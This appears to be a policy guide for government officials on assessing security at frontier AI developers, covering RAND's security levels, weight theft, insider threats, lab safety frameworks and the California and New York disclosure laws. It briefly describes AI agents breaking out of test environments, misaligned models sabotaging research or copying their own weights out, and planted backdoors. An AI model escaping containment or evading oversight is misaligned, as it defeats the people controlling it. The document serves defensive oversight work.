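# How governments can learn about and influence security at frontier AI developers

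## What there is to protect, and why governments take an interest

A frontier AI developer, also called a lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Each holds trained models, unpublished research and large computing systems that outsiders would like to steal or tamper with, and each decides largely for itself how to guard them. Lab security practice means the technical, physical and personnel measures a developer uses to protect these things and to contain the models it is testing. Governments take an interest because a security failure could harm people who have no dealings with the company, and because some of the likely thieves are foreign states. But governments have difficulty learning about lab security because private firms hold most of the relevant facts.

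### What a developer has to protect

Among the assets to protect, a model's weights have drawn the most attention. These are the numbers that training produces, and they encode what the model can do. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on weights partly because they cost far more to produce than to use. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Weights are also easier to defend than most secrets, because they fill terabytes, which makes copying them out noticeable, and because most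 staff can work through an interface that doesn't give them the whole file.

Training methods are much harder to guard. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examined the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences. Experts at their workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Such ideas are very valuable. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months.

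The harm from a stolen training method depends heavily on who takes it. The method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train models. A state with its own AI industry could use it for years, whereas a criminal gang could do little with it except sell it. Stolen weights, by contrast, give any thief with suitable hardware one working model at once.

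Developers also hold unreleased models, including future releases still in testing and models kept for the company's own research. A 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argued that theft of these models is the more serious threat to the United States. A Chinese developer that obtained one could use its outputs to train smaller, cheaper models with similar abilities (a process called distillation) and so get around US controls on chip exports. The article also raised the possibility that foreign hackers might come to know more about unreleased American models than American officials do.

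The computing systems on which all this runs also need protection, as does the data that passes through them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a non-profit task force of lab engineers, government security specialists and data-centre operators, counts a model's inputs and outputs among the critical assets. Poisoned inputs can plant a hidden behaviour in the model, and outsiders who collect its outputs in bulk can use them to imitate it. The standard therefore aims to protect integrity (nobody has altered the model) and availability (it still runs when needed), as well as to prevent theft. A search for stolen files would miss an attacker who plants a hidden behaviour, because nothing has been taken.

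### Who might attack

The familiar attackers are criminals, who want something they can sell or hold to ransom, and competitors, who want research that would save them money and time.

States operate on a larger scale. RAND cited press reports that US intelligence agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and a 2023 remark by the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. These figures are old and indirect, but better ones are hard to find. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

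The public record of security incidents at AI companies is fairly thin. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The Cipher Brief cites a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed details of AI system design, and the charges US prosecutors brought in 2024 against a former Google employee over AI trade secrets. None of these is a known theft of frontier weights by a state, but given what RAND's interviewees said about secrecy, that is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened.

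An insider threat is the risk that a person with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages, willingly or under pressure. RAND's experts disagreed about many kinds of attack but largely agreed that insiders are a serious threat. The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted put human intelligence first among threats to training methods. Human intelligence covers bribery, extortion, seduction and the planting of job candidates. It also covers engineers talking too much at conferences, which software controls do little to prevent.

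Developers have had to count their own models among possible attackers since 2026, when AI agents under test broke out of their test environments. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model, which might sabotage research or copy itself out, as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of the problem. This is plausible because a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a weight store, for example, works the same way whether a spy or a model is sending the data. But the overlap is limited, because a developer has to give an agent tools and computing power to test it at all, whereas it can refuse to hire an engineer it finds suspicious. The draft leaves measures specific to misaligned models to later versions.

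### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study also introduced the scale that most discussions of the subject now use. The scale sorts attacks by the people, time and money behind them, and defines each security level (SL) by the class of attack a system can withstand.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
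| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Insider-threat programme, restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
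| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

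The step from SL3 to SL4 deserves the most attention from policymakers, because attacks at SL4 could be frequent. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 operations of that size a year. It says a system at SL4 can "likely" stop "most" such operations, and for SL5 it says only that such a claim could plausibly be made. Repeated attempts make a breach more likely. If a defence stopped 95 per cent of operations, to take an invented figure, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeded.

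The experts behind the scale agreed closely about the measures for SL1 and SL2 but much less about those for the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offers the lists as benchmarks for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

The scale also covers only theft of weights, not sabotage or models that escape. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added a parallel scale for training methods, and they note that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. So a claim that a lab "is at SL3" means little unless the reader knows which asset it refers to.

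Public estimates of developers' security levels are rough. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting unreleased models, puts frontier companies at broadly SL3, which is enough to protect against crime syndicates and insiders but not states. Lisa Thiergart, lead author of the SL5 draft, gave a slightly lower estimate in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights. She thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She also pointed out that none of this is publicly stated, so both estimates are informed judgement. The difference matters because protection against insiders begins only at SL3.

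Both estimates suggest that the labs cannot stop capable states, and developers' own documents have supported this. Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), set a security standard meant to withstand criminals, corporate spies and employees, but state-sponsored programmes only where they use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against state-level theft. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible for anyone. Sella Nevo, that study's lead author, later argued that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority state operation (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

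### Whether governments should be involved

The economic argument for government involvement is that losses from poor security can fall on people other than the developer, which economists call an externality. Nevo gives the example of a foreign power that plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in wartime. The backdoor does not reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to spend heavily on finding it. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a lab that pays for strong security falls behind rivals that do not.

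*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) adds that labs follow different standards and tighten security at different points, and that former employees have described a lax approach to security, driven by a wish not to slow down. Voluntary promises give no assurance that labs will keep them when doing so is most burdensome.

A separate argument is that even a lab with every incentive to protect itself would lack things that only states have. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, concludes that no single company can deal with state attackers on its own. Governments hold classified intelligence about who is attacking and how. They run security clearances, while Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private vetting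 of staff can ever be good enough for SL5. Governments also employ people who break into well-defended foreign networks, and Nevo wants those people to test the labs.

Mitch and colleagues also set out the opposing case. Labs already have commercial and reputational reasons to protect their property, and several have published commitments to tighten security as their models improve. Many are rich and technically strong. Strict requirements could slow them down and give an advantage to competitors in China that face no such rules. They could also favour large firms, which can absorb the cost, over small ones trying to enter the market. There is also little precedent to show how much a security lapse at an AI company would harm society, so the case for federal rules is harder to make than it is for nuclear power.

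The objection about small firms weakens if requirements apply only to frontier developers, since few small firms train frontier models. The objection about speed is harder to dismiss. At the upper security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, which they say would probably change how the organisations work. Whether these measures are worthwhile depends mostly on how much damage a theft would do, and Mitch and colleagues concede that policy may rest on how decision-makers perceive a risk that nobody can yet measure.

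These objections apply much more to imposing security requirements than to asking labs about their security. A government that doubts the need for rules still needs to know how well the labs protect themselves, because whether market incentives suffice depends on what the labs actually do. Inquiries take staff time and the answers contain sensitive material, but these burdens are far smaller than that of rebuilding a data centre.

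Nevo is an author of the RAND scale, its extension to training methods, *AI Security Priorities* and the proposal for a sprint to SL5, so agreement among the four counts for less than four independent findings would. Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments and audits to labs and governments, and that Irregular helped design the interviews and the workshop. Their experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance among the priorities. Irregular would profit from that ranking, though the ranking may well be right, and RAND had reviewers with no financial stake check the work.

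### Testing a model is different from examining a lab

A model evaluation tests what a model can do. Testers give the model tasks, such as finding flaws in software or planning a laboratory procedure, and record how well it performs. They can usually do this through the same kind of interface that customers use. A government can learn from the results how dangerous the model would be in the wrong hands, but not how many employees can copy the weights, whether a dismissed contractor's password still works, or whether the test environment would contain a model that tried to escape. To learn those things, somebody has to examine the company's networks, buildings, staff procedures and records of past incidents.

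Common usage does not clearly distinguish a model's safety from its security. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, defines third-party evaluation of a model as an outside assessment of its capabilities, safety properties or security posture. Under that definition, two officials could each report that a model "has passed evaluation" when one means that it refused to help with a cyberattack and the other means that its weights are hard to steal.

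The two kinds of knowledge depend on each other. In their safety policies, developers commonly promise a certain standard of security once tests show that a model has reached a certain capability. Evaluating a model therefore indicates how much protection it needs, and examining the lab shows whether that protection exists. Whether an agent can escape likewise depends on both its skill and the security of the systems containing it. A government that has arranged to test models before release will learn what they can do, but may still know almost nothing about how well the lab protects them.

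Public bodies divide along roughly the same line, with some specialising in models and others in security:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence, helps to defend sensitive US systems, and under Executive Order 14409 sets the threshold of cyber capability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
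- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the US Department of Homeland Security, advises private companies and operators of critical infrastructure on defending their networks.
- The FBI investigates computer intrusions, economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets in the United States.
- The UK AI Security Institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models and studies the safeguards around them.
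- The UK National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organisations on security and helps them respond to serious attacks.
- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, which obliges those with the most capable models both to evaluate them and to protect them.

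## Work out what to ask a developer about its security

An official who asks a developer "Is your lab secure?" will almost always hear yes. That answer is of little use because it leaves out what the lab protects, against whom, and how anyone knows the protection works. RAND points out that organisations which set their own security requirements can reach very different views of what robust security takes, so two labs could both sincerely say yes and have quite different protection.

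A question is better if the answer is a number, a date, a document or something else that a second person could compare with a record. For example, someone could check the answer to "How many people can copy the full weights of your best model?" against an access list. "Do you restrict access to the weights?" is a much weaker question, because every lab restricts access to some degree.

Developers often reply that they "follow industry best practice". An official who hears this should ask which practices they mean, on which systems, and since when, because the phrase can leave a lot open. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, lists its recommendations in its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices. It recommends that developers give staff and software only the access they need, require two or more administrators for critical tasks, encrypt model weights,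 watch for insiders, and commission penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). This is sensible advice, but apart from naming encryption standards the brief sets almost no thresholds, and the Forum says its recommendations may not suit every firm in every situation. A lab could follow all of them whether ten people or five hundred are able to copy the weights.

### Six kinds of information

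The table sets out what an official needs to find out. All the answers in it are invented.

| What to find out | An answer that informs | An answer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| What the lab protects, and where it keeps copies | "We hold four copies of the weights: three in our two data centres and one at a customer's site." | "We store our models securely in the cloud." |
| Which attacker the lab designs its defences to stop | "Organised criminals and our own staff. We don't expect to stop a foreign intelligence service." | "We take all threats seriously." |
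| Which controls are in place and which the lab only plans | "Since March, two people have had to approve every copy. Our limit on outgoing data covers one site; the other follows in June." | "We follow industry best practice." |
| What tests of the controls found | "An outside team with a staff login reached the weight store in nine days. We have fixed four of its five findings." | "We carry out regular penetration tests." |
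| Past incidents and near misses | "Two this year. In one, a contractor's account stayed open for 40 days after he left. The logs show no use of it." | "We have never had a significant breach." |
| Who has the authority and budget to stop work | "The head of security can halt a training run alone, and did so in May." | "Security is everyone's responsibility." |

RAND distinguishes five settings in which a lab has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public service, and the premises of another organisation that runs the model. A thief needs to take the weights from only one of these, so the official should ask how many copies exist in each setting and how the lab knows the count is complete. Researchers may make extra copies for convenience, and even at SL2 RAND expects a lab either to block these or to search its network for them regularly.

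Training methods need separate questions because they are harder to contain than weights. The main defence, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. An official can ask how many people know all of an important method and how many devices store it.

A lab's other answers mean little unless it says which attackers it is defending against. It can do this by giving a level on RAND's scale for each asset. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, gives a usable answer. The company described more than 100 security controls and said they were aimed primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers, so it was not claiming to stop states. Because agents broke out of test environments in 2026, an official should also ask whether the lab counts its own models as attackers, and what an agent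 under test could reach if it misbehaved.

Labs often describe security controls they recommend or plan in the same language as controls they already have. In 2023, for example, Anthropic proposed two-party control for all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. No employee would have standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needed access would ask a colleague for it, for a limited time and with a business reason. Anthropic also wanted developers to adopt existing standards for secure software, which would let an outsider trace a released model back to the company that made it. It suggested that governments first write these practices into their purchasing rules, and that they treat the AI sector somewhat like critical infrastructure. But Anthropic said it was still implementing the measures itself, so a policymaker who read the proposals as an account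 of the company's security would have overestimated how secure it was.

By May 2025 Anthropic had listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among its existing controls, but it called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary". According to the fuller report on these safeguards, Anthropic may change them or turn them off. An official should therefore ask when each control began, which systems it covers, what exceptions exist, and whether it still applies. These questions are worth asking even about basic controls, because *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found it unclear whether leading developers used insider threat detection, access controls or confidential computing.

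Test results depend on what the testers could do. Testers who get a week and no access to the weights may well find nothing. For SL3, RAND calls for a very capable outside team with substantial funding, the system's design and code, an employee's login, and any further access it asks for. The team tests each layer of defence separately, and the lab counts the failure of one layer as a failure of the whole system. At SL4, RAND adds a program inside the weight store that keeps trying to send a message to the internet, so that the lab learns quickly if the store's isolation fails. An official can ask what was off limits, what the testers found, and which findings remain unfixed. If a report lists no findings at all, that probably reflects the test's limited scope more than the lab's security.

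A lab's claim that it has had no breaches is only as reliable as its ability to detect them. According to RAND, most of the advanced groups that break into networks go undiscovered for years. It helps to ask how far back the lab's logs go and when somebody last searched the network for signs of an intruder, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a compromise assessment. The official should also ask what the lab counts as an incident, since a lab with a narrow definition will report fewer. Near misses deserve as much attention as breaches because they show which controls failed and which one worked. A lab that reports several near misses may be better at detecting them than a lab that reports none.

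The size of a security team is one sign of its authority and budget. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is a team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is larger, and for SL4 it is about 100 people. These figures are rough, since at a company of 3,000 the 5 per cent rule gives 150 people for SL3, more than the benchmark for SL4. Authority is harder to measure than headcount. At SL4, RAND wants the security team to have a veto, "formally and in practice", over decisions about products and networks that could weaken security. An official can check whether the team has this power in practice by asking when it last delayed a release or refused a researcher access, and whether anybody overruled it. A lab that can't give an example may have had no such conflicts, but it is more likely that the security team loses them.

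### The controls a policymaker will hear about

Two-person authorisation means that nobody can take a sensitive step alone, such as copying the weights or changing the code that guards them. An attacker who bribes one employee or steals one password still needs a second. RAND warns that people can get around this control if software has an option to force a change through, or if staff can reach the files by another route. For SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights, so that an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. The control also depends on whether the second person really checks each request. One way to find out is to ask how many requests approvers refused in the past three months.

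Access limits set who can use the weights and how. RAND's benchmark for SL3 allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts what comes out, 50 to work on them directly in an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. The experts behind the benchmark disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

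The type of access matters as well as the number of people who have it. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless program that reads out a single weight on request, which an engineer could run repeatedly to get them all. Tighter limits make research harder, since many common tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights. A lab that claims strict limits should be able to explain how its researchers do this work.

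Insider monitoring combines background checks, records of what employees do on sensitive systems, automatic alerts about unusual behaviour, and ways for staff to report concerns. At SL3, RAND expects people with access to the weights to go through extensive screening every six months. Reporting by colleagues may be the most useful part. RAND cites a US Defense Department study in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information. The study covers only insiders who were caught, so the share among all insiders could be quite different. An official should ask whether the monitoring extends to contractors and to system administrators, who often have the widest access and may be able to edit the logs.

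A lab can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing decrypts the weights inside a sealed area of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this would be a major improvement, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not yet ready for large-scale use.

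An official learns little from the term alone, because the technique has many uses. RAND says that to protect weights, the sealed area must create the decryption key and never release it. It must also run only approved code, which may output only the model's response. Finally, the hardware must resist physical tampering, which the versions for AI chips did not do in 2024. An official should ask about each condition, including whether the lab's current chips resist tampering.

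Limits on outgoing data cap how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. A model's written answers are tiny compared with its weights, so in principle a connection can be fast enough to carry the answers but too slow to make stealing the weights practical. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

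### An illustrative example: how long it takes to copy a model

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and the developer stores each in 8 bits. The file is then 8 trillion bits, or about 1 terabyte. Copying it out takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

A thief may not need the complete file of a model's weights. RAND notes that models often still perform well when each weight is reduced to 4 bits, and that in models built from partly separate sub-networks, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

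| What the thief copies | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights at 8 bits | 22 hours | 93 days |
| All the weights at 4 bits | 11 hours | 46 days |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits | 3 hours | 12 days |

The figures let an official compare how long a theft would take with how long the lab would need to notice and stop it. If a full copy takes 22 hours, a thief who starts on Friday evening will finish before Monday, and a weekly review of the logs will come too late. If it takes 93 days, even a monthly review gives the lab several chances to catch it. So the official can ask how fast data can leave each site that holds the weights, counting all connections together. The official can also ask whether hardware or only software enforces the limit on that speed, who can raise it, and how long staff took to notice the copying in the last test.

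A limit can also sound stricter than it is. RAND provisionally suggests that, for SL4, total outgoing data in a year should not exceed about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For this model that is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of roughly 13 kilobits a second. A limit of 1 megabit a second is nearly 80 times looser and would let almost four complete copies of the weights out in a year if nobody noticed.

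The calculation assumes a single connection running at full speed, so a second one would halve the time. A thief can avoid the limit by walking out with a storage drive or finding another copy at a site without a limit. The public service is a particular difficulty because a data centre that answers millions of customers needs far more outgoing capacity than a research store, and a lab could truthfully quote only the store's limit. The calculation also does not apply to sabotage or the theft of training methods.

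### How the questions change with who is asking

Bommasani and colleagues say governments need information about AI developers to buy their products sensibly, design policy, and enforce rules. A legislator is mostly designing policy, and needs to know whether the labs' own efforts are enough and what a rule would cost. That means asking every lab the same questions, in terms that allow comparison, about which attackers it can stop today, which it expects to be able to stop in two years, and what stands in the way. Technical details of the defences would add little to the decision and could help an attacker if they became public.

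American legislators also have a legal reason to prefer factual questions. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty isn't too burdensome. A count of the people with access fits that description better than a company's opinion of its own security. The burden may also be small, since companies already produce much of this information for their own use.

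A regulator has the narrower task of comparing what a company does with what a law or the company's own commitment requires. It needs to know exactly which systems the requirement covers and when each control took effect on them, with records to prove it, such as access lists, test reports and change logs. It should ask the same questions again after a fixed interval, because a control in place at the first inspection may have lapsed by the second.

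An intelligence agency may already know more than the lab does about who is attacking the lab. It wants to hear from the lab about login attempts from unusual places, malicious files, strangers approaching staff, and job applicants with inconsistent histories. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that AI companies and national security agencies share such threat intelligence with each other, though some of the agencies' information is too sensitive to share because it would reveal their sources.

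On limits to outgoing data, for instance, a legislator might ask whether every site with weights has them and what it would cost to add them at the rest. A regulator would ask for the settings and for every change to them since the duty took effect. The agency would ask whether anyone has tried to move large amounts of data out, and to which addresses. It has to phrase this carefully, because asking about a particular supplier or employee would tell the lab whom it suspects. The agency's exchange with the lab, and much of the regulator's, will have to stay confidential.

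## Read what developers publish, and what state laws make them publish

Developers have already answered some of these questions in public. The largest publish long documents about how they manage their models' risks, and California law has required them to since 1 January 2026. An official who reads these documents first can spend a meeting with the company on what the documents don't cover.

### The main documents

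The most important document is the safety framework, a company's policy for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI calls this a "preparedness framework" and Anthropic a "responsible scaling policy". Most frameworks centre on a promise to strengthen protections, normally including protection of the weights, once tests show a dangerous capability.

A company publishes a system card when it releases a model, to report how it tested the model and what it found. A risk report gives the company's own assessment, as of a given date, of the dangers its models pose and how well its safeguards work. Both describe what the company has done, whereas a framework mostly contains promises. To find out whether a company kept a promise about security, a reader has to compare the framework with later system cards and risk reports. System cards may contain very little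 about the company's networks or staff, because they are mainly about the model.

### How to read a security passage

Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025 is a good one to practise reading, because it mixes a firm commitment with looser statements. The firm commitment is to protect the model weights against criminals, corporate spies and employees. An outside team could test this by imitating a criminal group or a dishonest employee and trying to get the weights. The commitment excludes targeted attacks by states, which a hurried reader could miss because the passage mentions states.

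Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against states, but that was only an aim and didn't oblige it to have anything in place. The list of controls it published in May 2025 falls between an aim and an obligation. It showed how Anthropic was meeting its existing standard at the time, but the company could drop any particular control.

A standard defined by the attackers it is meant to stop leaves out how many copies of the weights exist and what the last penetration test found. Because this one concerned the theft of weights, it also didn't cover the theft of training methods. An official could ask the company about each of these gaps.

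### What companies could show for their White House promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in 2024. One commitment was to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what the companies had published up to the end of 2024, including research papers and the rules of bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws). Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

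The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on weight security, which had three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies scored zero on all three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two out of three, and only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-threat programme.

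The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 per cent in its results. The company scores fit the lower figure. Three companies scored two points each, which leaves one each for Amazon and Google. The total is 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17 per cent.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company might have excellent protection that it prefers not to describe, and Wang and colleagues accept that too much openness about security could help an attacker. They also point out that some of the 16 companies largely don't develop models, so a promise about weights hardly applied to them. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum averaged 44 per cent for weight security, including Meta's zero.

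But secrecy explains only part of the result. At least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have published as much without much risk. The eight companies that scored zero on bug bounties are even harder to excuse, because a bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so a company has no security reason to hide one.

Wang and colleagues blame both the companies and the design of the commitments, because nobody was assigned to monitor whether the companies kept them. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and require those companies to report their progress publicly, perhaps after six months. They found that companies often remove old documents or bury them deep in their websites, so an official who relies on a published promise should save a dated copy.

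### How much the frameworks promise

The White House study tested whether companies could document promises that the government had largely written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the non-profit SaferAI published in December 2025, examined what companies promise in their own policies. SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have written much stronger frameworks by copying from each other.

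The median score was 21 per cent for "risk treatment", which covered security controls against the theft or escape of a model as well as safeguards against misuse. The gap between ordinary and best practice was widest for governance, meaning who takes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20 per cent, but a company that copied its peers' best practices would have scored 75 per cent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk. Weak governance matters for security too, because if a framework doesn't make clear who decides, a reader can't tell whether an objection from the security team would stop a release.

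The frameworks were often loosely worded. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps, including pausing development. They tended to promise to develop protections later instead of naming them in advance. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Some companies had also weakened commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

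The absolute scores are less informative than the differences between companies. The criteria are based on a risk management model that SaferAI's own staff helped develop, and they compare young companies with industries that have had decades to develop their practices. The graders also recorded only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it.

Anthropic scored 80 per cent in the White House study and 34 per cent in this one. The scores differ because the White House study gave companies credit for showing some evidence that they had met fairly general promises, while this one compared each company's policy with what a nuclear operator might have to write. Both teams explained every score, so an official can look up what a company had published on a particular point.

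Both studies describe a period when companies could choose whether to publish anything. The evidence on the White House commitments also ends before Anthropic published its list of controls. A larger change came when California's law took effect (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The largest developers now have to publish a framework and comply with it.

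### What California and New York require

The idea behind the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who called it "trust but verify". Companies know most about their own technology, so the state lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to publish what they do, and others check it independently. SB 53 mainly implements the publication part. New York will follow on 1 January 2027, when the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

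| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same ten topics |
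| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

The figure of 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, including later fine-tuning. Revenue includes that of affiliated companies. A small firm that trained a very capable model would have to publish some basic information about it, but not a framework.

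Both laws use the same words to require that the framework describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. This usefully covers tampering as well as theft, but it sets no minimum level of protection and doesn't require the company to name the attackers it can stop. On this wording, a company could meet the duty to publish by accurately describing weak security. The ten topics also don't mention training methods.

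Neither law defines "unreleased". The natural reading includes any model whose weights the company hasn't given out, even if customers use the model through an interface. But a company could argue that it has "released" every model it sells, which would exclude the weights most people are using. An official should ask which models a company's security passage covers.

Developers must also describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. This topic, another of the ten, is relevant to agents that break out of their test environments. Both laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage. A theft that only made a developer lose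 its lead over competitors would not qualify.

Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should make it harder to weaken a promise quietly, though they can still do so openly because they don't need anyone's permission. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks, how far outside evaluators took part, and what other steps they took under the framework, which they can do in a system card. Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents, and California's protects certain whistleblowers.

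SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The passage on security is therefore the easiest to justify cutting. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. An official can learn from the description that more detail exists and what to ask for. But SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send the full text to the state routinely, so the official may need some other legal power to see it.

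Both states also forbid developers above the computing threshold from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about how they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that lied would break the rule without facing a fine under these provisions.

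The New York law has features that California's lacks. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can make rules. A large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it at least every two years. According to the final New York State Senate text, the statement must identify the company's main owners and three contacts, and the contacts must handle inquiries from the office "or other governmental entities". An official from another government who doesn't know whom to approach at a company could start with these contacts.

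### Whether disclosure laws reward vague promises

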